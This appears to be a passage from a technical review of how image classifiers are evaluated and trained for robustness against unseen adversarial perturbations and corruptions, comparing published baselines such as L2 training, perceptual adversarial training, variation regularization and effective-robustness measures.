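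3. Increase ε until accuracy is close to zero. A plateau like DINOv2's, or accuracy that rises with ε, indicates a faulty attack. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L∞ limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any picture completely grey, so no model can do better than guessing. Some visual effects never remove all the information. The Pixel attack, for instance, can at most average the colours within each block, so its curve might level off above zero for a legitimate reason.

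4. Try images optimised against other models. If they fool the model more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack is too weak. Kaufmann and colleagues exchanged images among four networks, and the direct attack was stronger on average every time. For the three networks without adversarial training, the most damaging borrowed images came from the adversarially trained one, which makes such a network a good source. DINOv2 was not among the four.

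5. Compare the gradient search with a random search. The random search should do much worse, and if it fools the model on images that the gradient search missed, the gradients are probably misleading. The ImageNet-UA attacks passed easily, with 7.2% accuracy under gradient search against 74.1% under random search. But Kaufmann and colleagues do not name the model, and beating 1,000 random tries is a low standard. Carlini and colleagues recommend a few hundred thousand tries on about a hundred images, and comparing the two searches image by image, because a good average can hide a group of images on which the gradient search always fails.

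## What standard training methods score

Once the attacks work properly, a new training method needs baseline scores for comparison. Each score is specific to a particular network, dataset and year, and rarely carries over to another benchmark.

### ImageNet-100 and the case for L2 training

For the 2020 version of ImageNet-UA, Kang and colleagues adversarially trained 48 ResNet-50s on ImageNet-100 and ran eight attacks against each. The table gives some of the results, with the perturbation sizes used in training on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Because mUAR leaves out L∞ and L2, it covers only attacks that none of these networks trained on.

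| Training | Size | Clean accuracy (%) | UAR against L∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞ | 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞ | 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞ | 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞ | 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2 | 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| L2 | 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L2 | 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 50.5 |
| L∞ and L2 | 8 and 2,400 | 76.5 | 80.0 | 50.8 |
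| L∞ and L2 | 16 and 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Increasing the L∞ training size from 8 to 32 raises UAR against L∞ from 82.6 to 88.1 but lowers mUAR from 42.2 to 31.8. A developer who tested only against L∞ would choose size 16 and miss the drop in mUAR. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network fits L∞ perturbations so closely that it generalises less well to other attacks.

L2 training at size 1,200 beats L∞ training at size 8 on both clean accuracy and mUAR, and it keeps most of the protection that L∞ training gives against L∞ attacks. Compared with ordinary training, it substantially improves results against every attack except Fog.

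Kang and colleagues also trained on both attacks. They attacked each training image both ways and updated the network on whichever version had the higher loss. This doubled the computation and raised the best mUAR from 50.7 to 50.9, but the resulting network had a clean accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 76.8% for the best L2-trained network.

Training on other pairs of attacks did worse. A network trained on L∞ and Elastic together, at sizes 16 and 8, had a UAR of 43 against Elastic, while one trained on Elastic alone at size 8 had 91. L2 training became the recommended baseline because it was the best simple method and adding a second attack hardly improved it. Much better scores than this baseline's may still be possible, since networks trained on a given attack usually score above 80 against that attack.

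### ImageNet-UA in the 2023 version

Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the comparison on full ImageNet with their eight core attacks. Sizes here are on the 0 to 1 pixel scale.

| Model | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | L∞, 4/255 | 63.9 | 7.9 |
| ResNet-50 | L∞, 8/255 | 54.5 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 | L2, 3 | 62.8 | 12.2 |
| ResNet-50 | L2, 5 | 56.1 | 13.9 |
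| ConvNeXt-base | L∞, 4/255 | 76.1 | 22.3 |
| ViT-base | L∞, 4/255 | 76.8 | 25.8 |
| Swin-base | Ordinary | 85.3 | 15.2 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | Pretraining, no attacks | 87.3 | 19.2 |
| DINOv2 large | Pretraining, no attacks | 86.1 | 27.7 |

L2 training again scores higher than L∞ training among the ResNet-50s, but this time the whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Under JPEG, the L2-trained network has 39.7% accuracy and the L∞-trained one has 6.9%. Averaged over the other attacks, their accuracies are 10.2% and 10.4%. L∞ training doesn't always lead to weak resistance to JPEG, since the L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base and ViT-base have 39.0% and 52.6% accuracy under it. The 2020 results are better evidence for L2 training because they cover more training sizes and a wide range of attack strengths.

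L2 training might also score above 13.9 with larger perturbations. UA2 was still rising at size 5, which equals 1,275 on the older scale, and in the 2020 experiments mUAR kept rising until 2,400. A careful evaluator would try at least one larger size before using 13.9 as the baseline.

Architecture matters more than the choice between L2 and L∞. The ViT-base nearly doubles the UA2 of the best ResNet-50 and has the same clean accuracy as an ordinary ResNet-50. The main results include no L2-trained vision transformer, although that would be a natural baseline.

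Some large networks score well without adversarial training. DINOv2 has the highest UA2, but that figure may be too high because plain PGD is a weak attack against it. The ConvNeXt-V2 score is less doubtful, since plain PGD reduced that network's accuracy to zero under L∞ changes. A network can therefore have some robustness to visual effects and none to small pixel changes.

Kaufmann and colleagues also compared two generations of ConvNeXt at equal sizes. The newer version, V2, adds self-supervised pretraining (learning from images without labels) and a new normalisation layer.

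| Parameters | V1 clean (%) | V1 UA2 | V2 clean (%) | V2 UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 28 million | 82.1 | 5.1 | 83.0 | 9.8 |
| 89 million | 83.8 | 9.7 | 84.9 | 14.9 |
| 198 million | 84.3 | 10.6 | 85.8 | 19.1 |

The smallest V2 network matches the score of a V1 network three times its size. This comparison can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the new layer, because V2 always has both. Larger networks don't always score higher, since the "huge" version of V2 scores 17.7, below the smaller 198-million-parameter version.

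### Augmentation, with and without adversarial training

In 2020, augmentation looked like a promising alternative that needed less compute. AugMix raised a ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2, almost half the score of the best L2-trained network, and slightly improved its clean accuracy. Patch Gaussian reached 16.2 and Stylized-ImageNet 14.6.

The 2023 results are less encouraging.

| Augmentation of a ResNet-50 | UA2 |
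|---|---|
| None | 1.6 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 1.8 |
| DeepAugment | 3.0 |
| AugMix | 3.5 |
| Mixup | 4.8 |
| CutMix (pastes part of one photograph into another) | 6.1 |

A separate comparison in the same paper gives 1.0 for no augmentation and 6.0 for CutMix. AugMix now reaches only a quarter of the L2-trained network's score, probably because UAR gives most weight to mild attacks, against which augmentation can help, whereas UA2 uses a single medium strength that defeats nearly any undefended ResNet-50. DeepAugment with AugMix, the best method in the earlier ImageNet-C comparison, barely helps here.

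Augmentation and adversarial training seem to help against different attacks. In the 2020 results, AugMix raised UAR from 15.8 to 28.6 against Fog, where L2 training had helped little, but left it at 1.8 against JPEG. Combining the two approaches helped on CIFAR-10, where the augmentation PixMix, which blends training photographs with fractals and other intricate patterns, raised the UA2 of an L∞-trained network from 37.3 to 45.1.

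The next table gives this and other CIFAR-10 results from Kaufmann and colleagues. All the networks are WideResNet-28-10s, a wider relative of the ResNet.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, 4/255 | 89.3 | 37.3 |
| L∞, 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4 | 45.1 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 84.3 | 41.4 |
| L∞, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |
| L2, 1 | 82.3 | 45.8 |
| Meta Noise Generation | 88.9 | 51.1 |
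| L2, 0.5, on generated images | 95.2 | 51.2 |
| L∞, 4/255, on generated images | 92.4 | 51.5 |

PixMix improves both clean accuracy and UA2, which is unusual for a robustness method. However, several of the test attacks overlay patterns on the image, as PixMix does, so part of the UA2 gain could come from that resemblance. A feature distance like the one Mintun and colleagues used would help test this.

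Meta Noise Generation trains a second network to produce noise that protects against several Lp attacks at once. It does well, but ordinary adversarial training on 50 million images from a generative model does just as well and is more accurate on clean images. With that much data, the difference between L2 and L∞ training disappears. Anyone proposing a new method for CIFAR-10 should include this baseline, since it is now fairly easy to get a thousand times as many training images at 32 by 32 pixels.

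### Perceptual adversarial training

The methods so far were mostly developed for other goals, such as Lp robustness or clean accuracy. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, designed theirs specifically for unseen attacks. They wanted to train against every change that people would hardly notice, but that set can't be computed exactly, so they approximated it with the LPIPS distance.

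The distance between two images comes from these steps.

1. Pass both images through a network and record the output of every layer.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the outputs to length 1, then divide by the square root of the layer's area so that large layers do not dominate.
3. Join the results into one long list φ(x) for each image, and take the L2 distance between the two lists.

Perceptual adversarial training, or PAT, then follows the usual recipe with this distance as the limit. An attack has to stay within the limit while it raises the loss, and projecting back onto such an irregular set is hard. The strongest attack in the paper, LPA, uses a penalty instead:

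$$\max_{\tilde x}\ L(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ \|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|_2-\varepsilon\big).$$

The penalty is zero while the altered image x̃ stays within ε of the original x and grows steadily beyond it. LPA searches for a suitable penalty weight λ. Training uses a faster version that skips this search and may produce images farther than ε from x. The features can come from a fixed AlexNet or from the network being trained.

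Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether LPIPS tracks human perception by showing people pairs of images for a second each and asking whether the two images were the same. Across seven attack types, the LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference. The results also let them set each attack to a similar level of visibility, an alternative to calibrating strengths by ATA.

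The five held-out attacks are L∞, L2, JPEG, a spatial warp and a recolouring attack. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet-50s on ImageNet-100, with union accuracy over all five attacks in the last column.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Warp | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
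| PAT, AlexNet features | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 |
| PAT, own features | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |

PAT with AlexNet features scores nearly the same as L2 training on clean images and under the L∞, L2 and JPEG attacks. It does better only under the warping and recolouring attacks, as the theory behind PAT would predict, because L2 distance measures those changes badly.

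PAT's gain in average accuracy over L2 training is smaller than the paper by Laidlaw and colleagues suggests. On the four attacks other than L2, the L2-trained network averages 39.2% and PAT with its own features averages 48.6%. Laidlaw and colleagues report a mean of 31.5% for the L2-trained network, apparently because they divided the sum of its accuracies on the four unseen attacks by five.

On CIFAR-10, PAT reached a union accuracy of 27.8% against four attacks held out of its training. A network trained on all four attacks reached 21.4% and took four times as long to train. But PAT's clean accuracy was lower, at 71.6% compared with 84.0%.

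No model was trained explicitly on these attacks, but LPA also succeeded on nearly every test image where the L2 or warping attack did. PAT therefore trains on a broad set of changes that already includes much of the test. The visible overlays of ImageNet-UA are further from its training, and PAT's advantage is smaller there. On ImageNet-100, Kaufmann and colleagues measured a UA2 of 26.2 for PAT and 25.0 for the best L2-trained network, although their text gives a lower baseline.

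PAT also falls far short of making networks robust to every perturbation within its limit. LPA, the strongest attack within that limit, reduced the best ImageNet-100 network to 2.4% accuracy. The benefit of PAT therefore seems to come from exposing the network to varied changes during training.

### Variation regularization

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, started from a stricter definition. For them, an attack is unforeseen only if it can do everything the training attack can do and more. Call the set of changes allowed in training S and the larger test set T. They define the variation of a network's features h over a set of changes N as

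$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{u,v\in N(x)}\big\lVert h(u)-h(v)\big\rVert_2\Big].$$

Here u and v are two altered versions of the same picture x. The variation V(h, T) is the largest possible distance between their features, averaged over pictures. Moving from S to T provably raises the average loss by at most a constant times V(h, T).

Developers don't know T, so they can't reduce V(h, T) directly. Variation regularization reduces V(h, S) instead, by adding a penalty to the adversarial training loss:

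$$\max_{u\in S(x)}L(f(u),y)+\lambda\max_{u,v\in S(x)}\big\lVert h(u)-h(v)\big\rVert_2.$$

In the main experiments, h is the list of raw category scores. If two altered versions of a picture have scores of (6, 2) and (3, 6), the scores differ by 3 and −4, so the distance between them is 5. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is 2.5. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the version with the highest loss, while this penalty also discourages large score differences between versions that the network classifies correctly.

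The method works only if small variation over S implies small variation over T. Dai and colleagues prove that it does for linear features and Lp attacks. They also measured 315 saved ResNet-18s for each training attack and found that L∞ and L2 variation were roughly proportional. They have no such evidence for warping, where the method helps most.

The held-out attacks were L∞ and L2 perturbations larger than the training size, a warping attack and a recolouring attack. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. The last two columns also include the training attack, and the union covers all the attacks.

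| Training | Clean | Training attack | Warp | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| L2 with the penalty | 85.2 | 67.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| L∞ | 82.8 | 47.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| L∞ with the penalty | 72.9 | 48.8 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

L2 training lowers accuracy on clean images by 3.3 points and raises accuracy under warping by 33.6 points, a tradeoff many users would accept. L∞ training reaches a similar union score but lowers clean accuracy by about 10 points. Larger L∞ and L2 changes test whether robustness extends to a new strength, so warping is the better evidence here about unseen types of perturbation.

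The penalty can also be added to PAT. On CIFAR-10, PAT with a limit of 0.5 had a clean accuracy of 86.6% and a union accuracy of 2.1%. Adding the penalty raised union accuracy to 24.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. With a limit of 1, the penalty raised union accuracy only from 27.8% to 28.8%, but it raised accuracy against LPA (at a limit of 0.5) from 9.8% to 30.8%.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the combination on the ImageNet-100 version of their benchmark. UA2 rose from 26.2 to 29.5, the highest score in that comparison, while clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.4%. The improvement over L2 training is real but modest, given that both methods were designed to improve robustness.

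### Corruption scores in 2026

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides newer baselines for corruptions. Its method compares a network's early features on clean and corrupted images during the first few epochs. It keeps the filters whose outputs change least and replaces the rest with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies of the kept filters.

The table gives mCE first without this method, then with it. 3DCC is a set of twelve corruptions that take the scene's three-dimensional layout into account. The ImageNet-C-bar figures are also mCE, so they are not comparable with the plain error rates given earlier for that benchmark.

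| Network and training | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | 3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 75.7, 74.5 | 76.7, 72.4 | 79.4, 78.2 | 73.2, 71.3 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 76.2, 74.9 | 72.8, 68.1 | 74.8, 75.4 | 70.3, 68.3 |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 76.7, 74.9 | 71.7, 68.1 | 71.4, 71.1 | 70.1, 68.8 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 80.7, 79.5 | 66.5, 61.5 | 66.1, 65.0 | 62.3, 60.9 |
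| ConvNeXt-base, modern recipe | 84.0, 82.9 | 53.6, 50.7 | 53.1, 50.1 | 53.1, 51.8 |

The modern training recipe combines several augmentations with 600 epochs of training instead of 90. Alone, it lowers the ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C by 10 points, more than twice the reduction the new method achieves on the ordinary network. The recipe was not designed for corruption robustness, and it also improves clean accuracy by 5 points.

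For the four ResNet-50s, the new method lowers mCE by an average of 4.4 points on ImageNet-C but only 0.5 on ImageNet-C-bar. Yang and colleagues choose the filters using images with altered contrast and added noise, both of which appear in ImageNet-C, and this probably explains the difference. Under the rule for separating seen from unseen perturbations, those families belong in the knowledge set. The overlap doesn't explain everything, however, because ConvNeXt-base improves by about 3 points on each benchmark.

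The AugMix row shows that baselines taken from other papers can mislead. Yang and colleagues report an mCE of 72.8 for a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, while Kaufmann and colleagues report 65.7. A new method with an mCE of 69 would therefore look better than AugMix if compared with the first result, but worse if compared with the second.

### Training data and model size

Kang and colleagues found that pretraining on roughly a billion images raised a large network's mUAR only from 13.4 to 19.0. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) covers 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The researchers tested them on colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask, new backgrounds, ImageNet-C and the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R. The paper calls these black-box attacks, but they don't adapt to the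 model, so most are closer to corruptions.

Their measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the perturbation, so lower is better. When each factor was considered alone, ten times as much data was associated with a rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many parameters with a rate 13.4 points lower. But large models are usually trained on large datasets, and when both factors were fitted together, the difference was 12.5 points for model size and only 0.5 for data.

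That second fit probably understates the value of data. The 36 models differ in architecture, training method and data quality, and a regression on two numbers can't remove those differences. Closer comparisons point to a larger effect:

- Two CLIP models with the same architecture and the same method of selecting data had rates of 27.1% with 400 million images and 24.3% with 2.5 billion. That is about 3.5 points for a tenfold increase.
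- A BEiTv2 model improved from 25.4% to 20.1% when its fine-tuning included about 14 million images instead of 1.2 million, or about 5 points for a tenfold increase.

Both pairs are closer to the simple fit than to the combined one, but two is a small sample. The source of the data also matters. Another CLIP model of the same size, trained on 2 billion images from two collections, had a rate of 18.5%, well below that of the model trained on 2.5 billion.

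The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million images, had the lowest rate, 10.3%. SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images had rates nearly as low. The test used no gradients, so gradient masking cannot explain DINOv2's low rate. The result supports using DINOv2 where perturbations arise by chance, but it does not show that the model would withstand an adversary who can inspect it.

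### Scores that no longer make good targets

An ordinary ResNet-50, with an mCE of 76.7, is a weak baseline for a new method in 2026. The same architecture reaches 66.5 with a standard training recipe, and an improvement that disappears when combined with that recipe has little practical value. On ImageNet-UA, the L2-trained ResNet-50 is still useful for isolating the effect of a training method, but the L∞-trained ViT-base has almost twice its UA2 and is 20 points more accurate on clean images. Any claim of a general advance in robustness should therefore include a comparison with the ViT.

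The adversarial figures are also older than the corruption figures. The mUAR results date from 2020 and the UA2 results from 2023. Neither of the newer studies, one by Zimmerli and colleagues and the other by Yang and colleagues, reports gradient-based attacks with these visual effects. Developers can get a current adversarial baseline by running the eight core attacks on a recent pretrained model, using both APGD and PGD.

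## Comparing training methods fairly

A network trained with a new method may score higher than others because the method is better, or because the network is larger, was trained on more images or went through more rounds of tuning. Before crediting the method, an evaluator has to keep these other factors equal or estimate how much they contribute.

### What has to match

Architecture and training data can each matter more than the training method. In the 2023 text, replacing a ResNet-50 with a ViT-base raised the UA2 of L∞-trained networks by at least 14 points, as did replacing ordinary CIFAR-10 images with generated ones. None of the specialised methods there improved a well-chosen baseline by as much.

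The computation needed for training depends on the number of epochs, the number of attacks per image and the number of steps in each attack. A method that attacks every training image in three ways needs roughly three times the computation of one that attacks each image once. The first method's developers should therefore check whether the baseline would improve just as much with a longer run or a larger network.

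Readers can't easily see how much each method was tuned. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and then set a new record for adversarial robustness just by choosing better settings for large-scale adversarial training. An old method with carefully chosen settings can therefore beat a new method with ordinary ones. Developers should try the same number of settings for each method and choose among those settings using the same validation perturbations.

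Developers can't set clean accuracy directly, but they can train each method at several perturbation sizes and compare networks whose clean accuracies are close. Kaufmann and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet at three sizes per norm, which is enough for a rough comparison. At clean accuracies of about 63% and 55%, the L2-trained networks lead the L∞-trained ones by about 4 points of UA2. At 69.1%, both networks have a UA2 of exactly 6.4, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Lower clean accuracy therefore does not explain the lead of L2 training at the two stronger settings.

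A fair comparison also requires equally thorough attacks on every model, over a range of strengths. According to *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023), a model's advantage at one severity may disappear when the same shift becomes only slightly stronger. Equally thorough attacks may need different settings for different models. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) found that 200 steps were enough to attack ordinary adversarially trained networks, but they needed up to 1,000 against their own method. Giving every model 200 steps would have overstated the new method's robustness.

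### The gain from Meta Noise Generation

Meta Noise Generation, which learns protective noise against several Lp attacks, has a clean accuracy of 88.9% and a UA2 of 51.1 on CIFAR-10-UA, the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. Its improvement depends on the baseline. Kaufmann and colleagues report a gain of 29.7 points in their main text and 11.3 in an appendix, and other results in the paper would make it smaller still.

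| Baseline | Clean accuracy (%) | UA2 | Lead of Meta Noise Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, size 2 | 95.5 | 21.4 | 29.7 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 86.5 | 39.8 | 11.3 |
| L2, size 1 | 82.3 | 45.8 | 5.3 |
| L∞, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 | 3.7 |
| L∞, 4/255, on generated images | 92.4 | 51.5 | −0.4 |

The clean accuracies show that something is wrong with the baseline of 21.4. That network classifies 95.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a network with no adversarial training. L2 training at size 1 lowered clean accuracy to 82.3%, so size 2 should have lowered it further. The network was probably trained on much weaker attacks than its label suggests. The main text calls it the best Lp baseline, although the table also lists the L∞-trained network at 39.8.

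The architectures appear to match, since MultiRobustBench also lists Meta Noise Generation as a WideResNet-28-10.

Meta Noise Generation and the baselines in the UA2 table were probably not trained on the same data. Dai and colleagues list two versions of Meta Noise Generation on their leaderboard, one trained with extra images (88.87% clean accuracy) and one without (81.45%). The network in the UA2 table has 88.9% clean accuracy, so it is very likely the one with extra images. As far as the paper indicates, the baselines, which score 39.8 and 45.8, were trained without them. The version with extra images also has the higher average CR, so the images may account for part of the 5.3-point lead in UA2.

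Running CIFAR-10-UA on the version of Meta Noise Generation trained without extra images would largely settle the question. That version's clean accuracy is within a percentage point of the L2-trained network's 82.3%, and the two share an architecture and a training set. They would still differ in their training attacks, because Meta Noise Generation picks an L1, L2 or L∞ attack at random for each image. Since it uses only one attack per image, the variety does not triple the computation.

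The evidence so far supports only the claim that Meta Noise Generation beats L2 training by about 5 points of UA2 and 7 points of clean accuracy, probably in part because it used more data.

Perceptual adversarial training has a similar problem on ImageNet-100. The main text compares its UA2 of 26.2 with a baseline of 22.6, a gain of 3.6 points. The appendix lists an L2-trained network with a UA2 of 25.0, which reduces the gain to 1.2 points. Two thirds of the reported gain therefore came from the choice of baseline, although the method is still better on both UA2 and clean accuracy (75.0% against 71.6%).

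### Effective robustness

Models often differ in clean accuracy, which makes their robustness hard to compare. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two models. Model A scores 80% on a standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, such as photographs from a different source. Model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for A.

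*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) uses the ratio of shifted to standard accuracy, which would be 0.94 for A and 0.84 for B. Like the raw drop, this ratio doesn't take into account how much accuracy a model of that quality normally loses. Effective robustness does, by comparing each model with a trend across ordinary ones:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

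Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted set, and β gives the accuracy that the trend predicts on the shifted set.

1. Test a varied group of ordinary models on both sets. Taori and colleagues used 78 ImageNet models without special robustness training.
2. Convert every accuracy p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)).
3. Fit a straight line that predicts the logit of shifted accuracy from the logit of standard accuracy.
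4. Read off the line's prediction for the new model and convert it back to an accuracy.
5. Subtract that prediction from the model's actual shifted accuracy.

The logit scale stretches differences in accuracy near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 90% to 96% are each about one unit. On this scale, the line explained nearly all the variation among ordinary models on ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00) and most of it on ObjectNet (r² = 0.95), a set of objects in unusual positions and scenes.

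Suppose the fitted line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.69, which means the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. A model with 75% standard accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, so the line predicts odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If the model actually scores 64%, its effective robustness is +4 points.

A training method can move a model above the line and still make it less accurate on shifted data. Suppose a model starts on the line, with 80% standard accuracy and 66.7% shifted accuracy, and ends above it with a shifted accuracy of only 64%. Taori and colleagues call the change in shifted accuracy, here −2.7 points, relative robustness. They argue that a useful method should improve both relative and effective robustness. Adversarial training didn't do so on sets of similar video frames, where a model must be right even on the worst frame. In one collection of these sets, adversarially trained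 models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, meaning that they got fewer of the shifted images right than ordinary networks did.

Across 204 models, only training on much more data improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, and it did not do so reliably. On ImageNet-V2, effective robustness was 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories and −0.2 points for one trained on 300 million of Google's images.

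#### When the trend line misleads

The line used to predict accuracy under shift was fitted to ordinary models trained on ImageNet, so their standard accuracy measures performance on images like those they trained on. For a web-trained model such as CLIP, ImageNet is itself a distribution shift, so CLIP's ImageNet accuracy may understate its general ability. The accuracy predicted from the line would then be too low, and CLIP's effective robustness would be overestimated.

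A web-trained model might score 75% on ImageNet, 85% on new photographs from the web and 70% on the shifted set. The same line predicts 60% on the shifted set from the model's ImageNet accuracy, so the model is 10 points above the prediction. If a line with the same slope and intercept related accuracy on web photographs to accuracy on the shifted set, the prediction would be 73.9%, and the model would be almost 4 points below it.

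One repair is to test every model on several standard sets, one for each source of training data, and to predict shifted accuracy from all of them together:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta=a+b_1\,\text{logit}(x_1)+b_2\,\text{logit}(x_2),$$

where x₁ might be accuracy on ImageNet and x₂ accuracy on held-out web photographs. Another is to fit a separate line for each training set, using ordinary models of different sizes trained on it. The cleanest option is to retrain the competing methods on the same data, which is often too expensive. The first two repairs also require access to the training data, or at least to a fair sample of it, so they are little use for a model whose developers keep the data private.

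The trend may also have a different shape. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than that network score close to chance on it, while among stronger models, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted two lines that meet at the ResNet-50. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that models with higher in-distribution accuracy sometimes have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. An evaluator should plot the ordinary models before using any line fitted to them.

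### Whether known attacks predict unseen ones

A separate test for unseen perturbations is needed only if accuracy under the training attack does not predict accuracy under other attacks. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined whether it does, using 706 models, of which 187 came from published work and the rest were their own. Most were trained against L∞ or L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, or against L∞ attacks on ImageNet.

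They used six other attacks: a larger perturbation in the training norm, a perturbation in a different norm, two attacks limited by LPIPS distance (PPGD and LPA), the StAdv warp and the ReColor colour change. For each, they fitted a line predicting a model's accuracy under that attack from its accuracy under the training attack. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy between models that the line explains.

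- For other Lp attacks, R² was above 0.7 in every setting, and it was higher for a new size than for a new norm.
- For LPA and StAdv, it was close to 0 among CIFAR-10 models trained on L∞ attacks.
- ReColor was the exception among the non-Lp attacks, since Lp robustness predicted it well.

An L∞ leaderboard therefore predicts robustness to other pixel attacks reasonably well, but robustness to warping very poorly. This seems to conflict with the 2023 text, in which Lp robustness correlates with UA2 among adversarially trained models. However, the two studies used different attacks, and UA2 is an average over eight attacks, which could hide a lack of correlation on some of them.

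Li and colleagues also criticise an earlier RobustBench analysis that covered only 39 models, all ResNets or WideResNets. Models that similar are likely to follow a linear trend anyway, and that trend may not hold for other designs.

Some models move a long way in the rankings. The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models in percent.

| Model | Training attack (L∞) | Average of six other attacks |
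|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 trained with generated images | 70.7 | 35.8 |
| Adaptive smoothing (combines two networks) | 69.5 | 46.7 |
| HAT (adversarial training with extra "helper" images) | 60.9 | 30.2 |
| Hypersphere embedding (normalises features and weights) | 53.8 | 46.2 |

Hypersphere embedding ranks 70th under the training attack but third overall in OODRobustBench, which also counts attacks on corrupted images and on images from other datasets. HAT falls from 22nd to 57th, mainly because its accuracy under attack drops sharply on noisy images. The LPIPS attacks ran for 40 steps and the warping and colour attacks for 100, and none is as varied as AutoAttack, so they could overestimate the robustness of a network that rescales its outputs or combines two models. An evaluator should repeat them with other losses and more steps before crediting the large gains.

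#### Effective robustness under attack

Li and colleagues adapted effective robustness to this setting by replacing both accuracies with accuracies under attack. Scaling up a network improved its accuracy under unseen attacks, but improved its accuracy under the training attack so much more that the network fell below the trend between the two. The larger network is still the better choice for a developer who cares about absolute accuracy.

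Li and colleagues also extended the line to a hypothetical model with 100% accuracy under its training attack. The predicted average accuracy under the six other attacks was 52% for L∞ training on CIFAR-10 and 35% for L2 training. These figures suggest that more progress on known attacks will not be enough, but they are rough. The best L∞ model reaches 71% accuracy under its training attack, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. They also fitted the line to raw accuracies, which don't necessarily follow a straight line up to 100%.

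Their tests of specialised methods show why architectures and training attacks need checking. Variation regularization and ordinary L∞ training both used a ResNet-18, so that comparison is nearly matched. The variation penalty raised average accuracy under the six attacks from 27.9% to 31.0%, but again lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points. Adding the penalty to perceptual adversarial training gave 47.8%, but this result is not directly comparable because the network was a ResNet-50 and had trained on LPIPS-limited attacks, the family to which two of the six test attacks belong.

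Independent tests can also lead to a different conclusion about a method than its developers reached. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* treats each training attack as a separate domain and encourages the network to do equally well on all of them. Its abstract reports that worst-case robustness on the training attacks is similar or superior to that of existing methods. In OODRobustBench, a ResNet-18 trained this way averaged 26.1% under the six attacks, below the 27.9% of ordinary L∞ training. Both results can be true because a method can raise a model's worst-case score while lowering its average.

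### Controlled runs on size, epochs and data

Leaderboards mix the effects of training method, network and data. To separate them, Dai and colleagues trained their own ResNets on CIFAR-10 and changed one factor at a time. They repeated the experiments with L∞, L2 and LPIPS-limited training attacks, and with a mixture of L1, L2 and L∞. They ran each single-attack configuration three times. They scored models by average and worst-case CR, which compare a model with networks trained on each attack.

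| Change | Average CR | Worst-case CR |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network (ResNet-50 or 101 instead of 18 or 34) | Generally lower | Generally lower |
| More epochs (up to 200 for the single training attacks) | Higher | Lower, or flat after an early fall |
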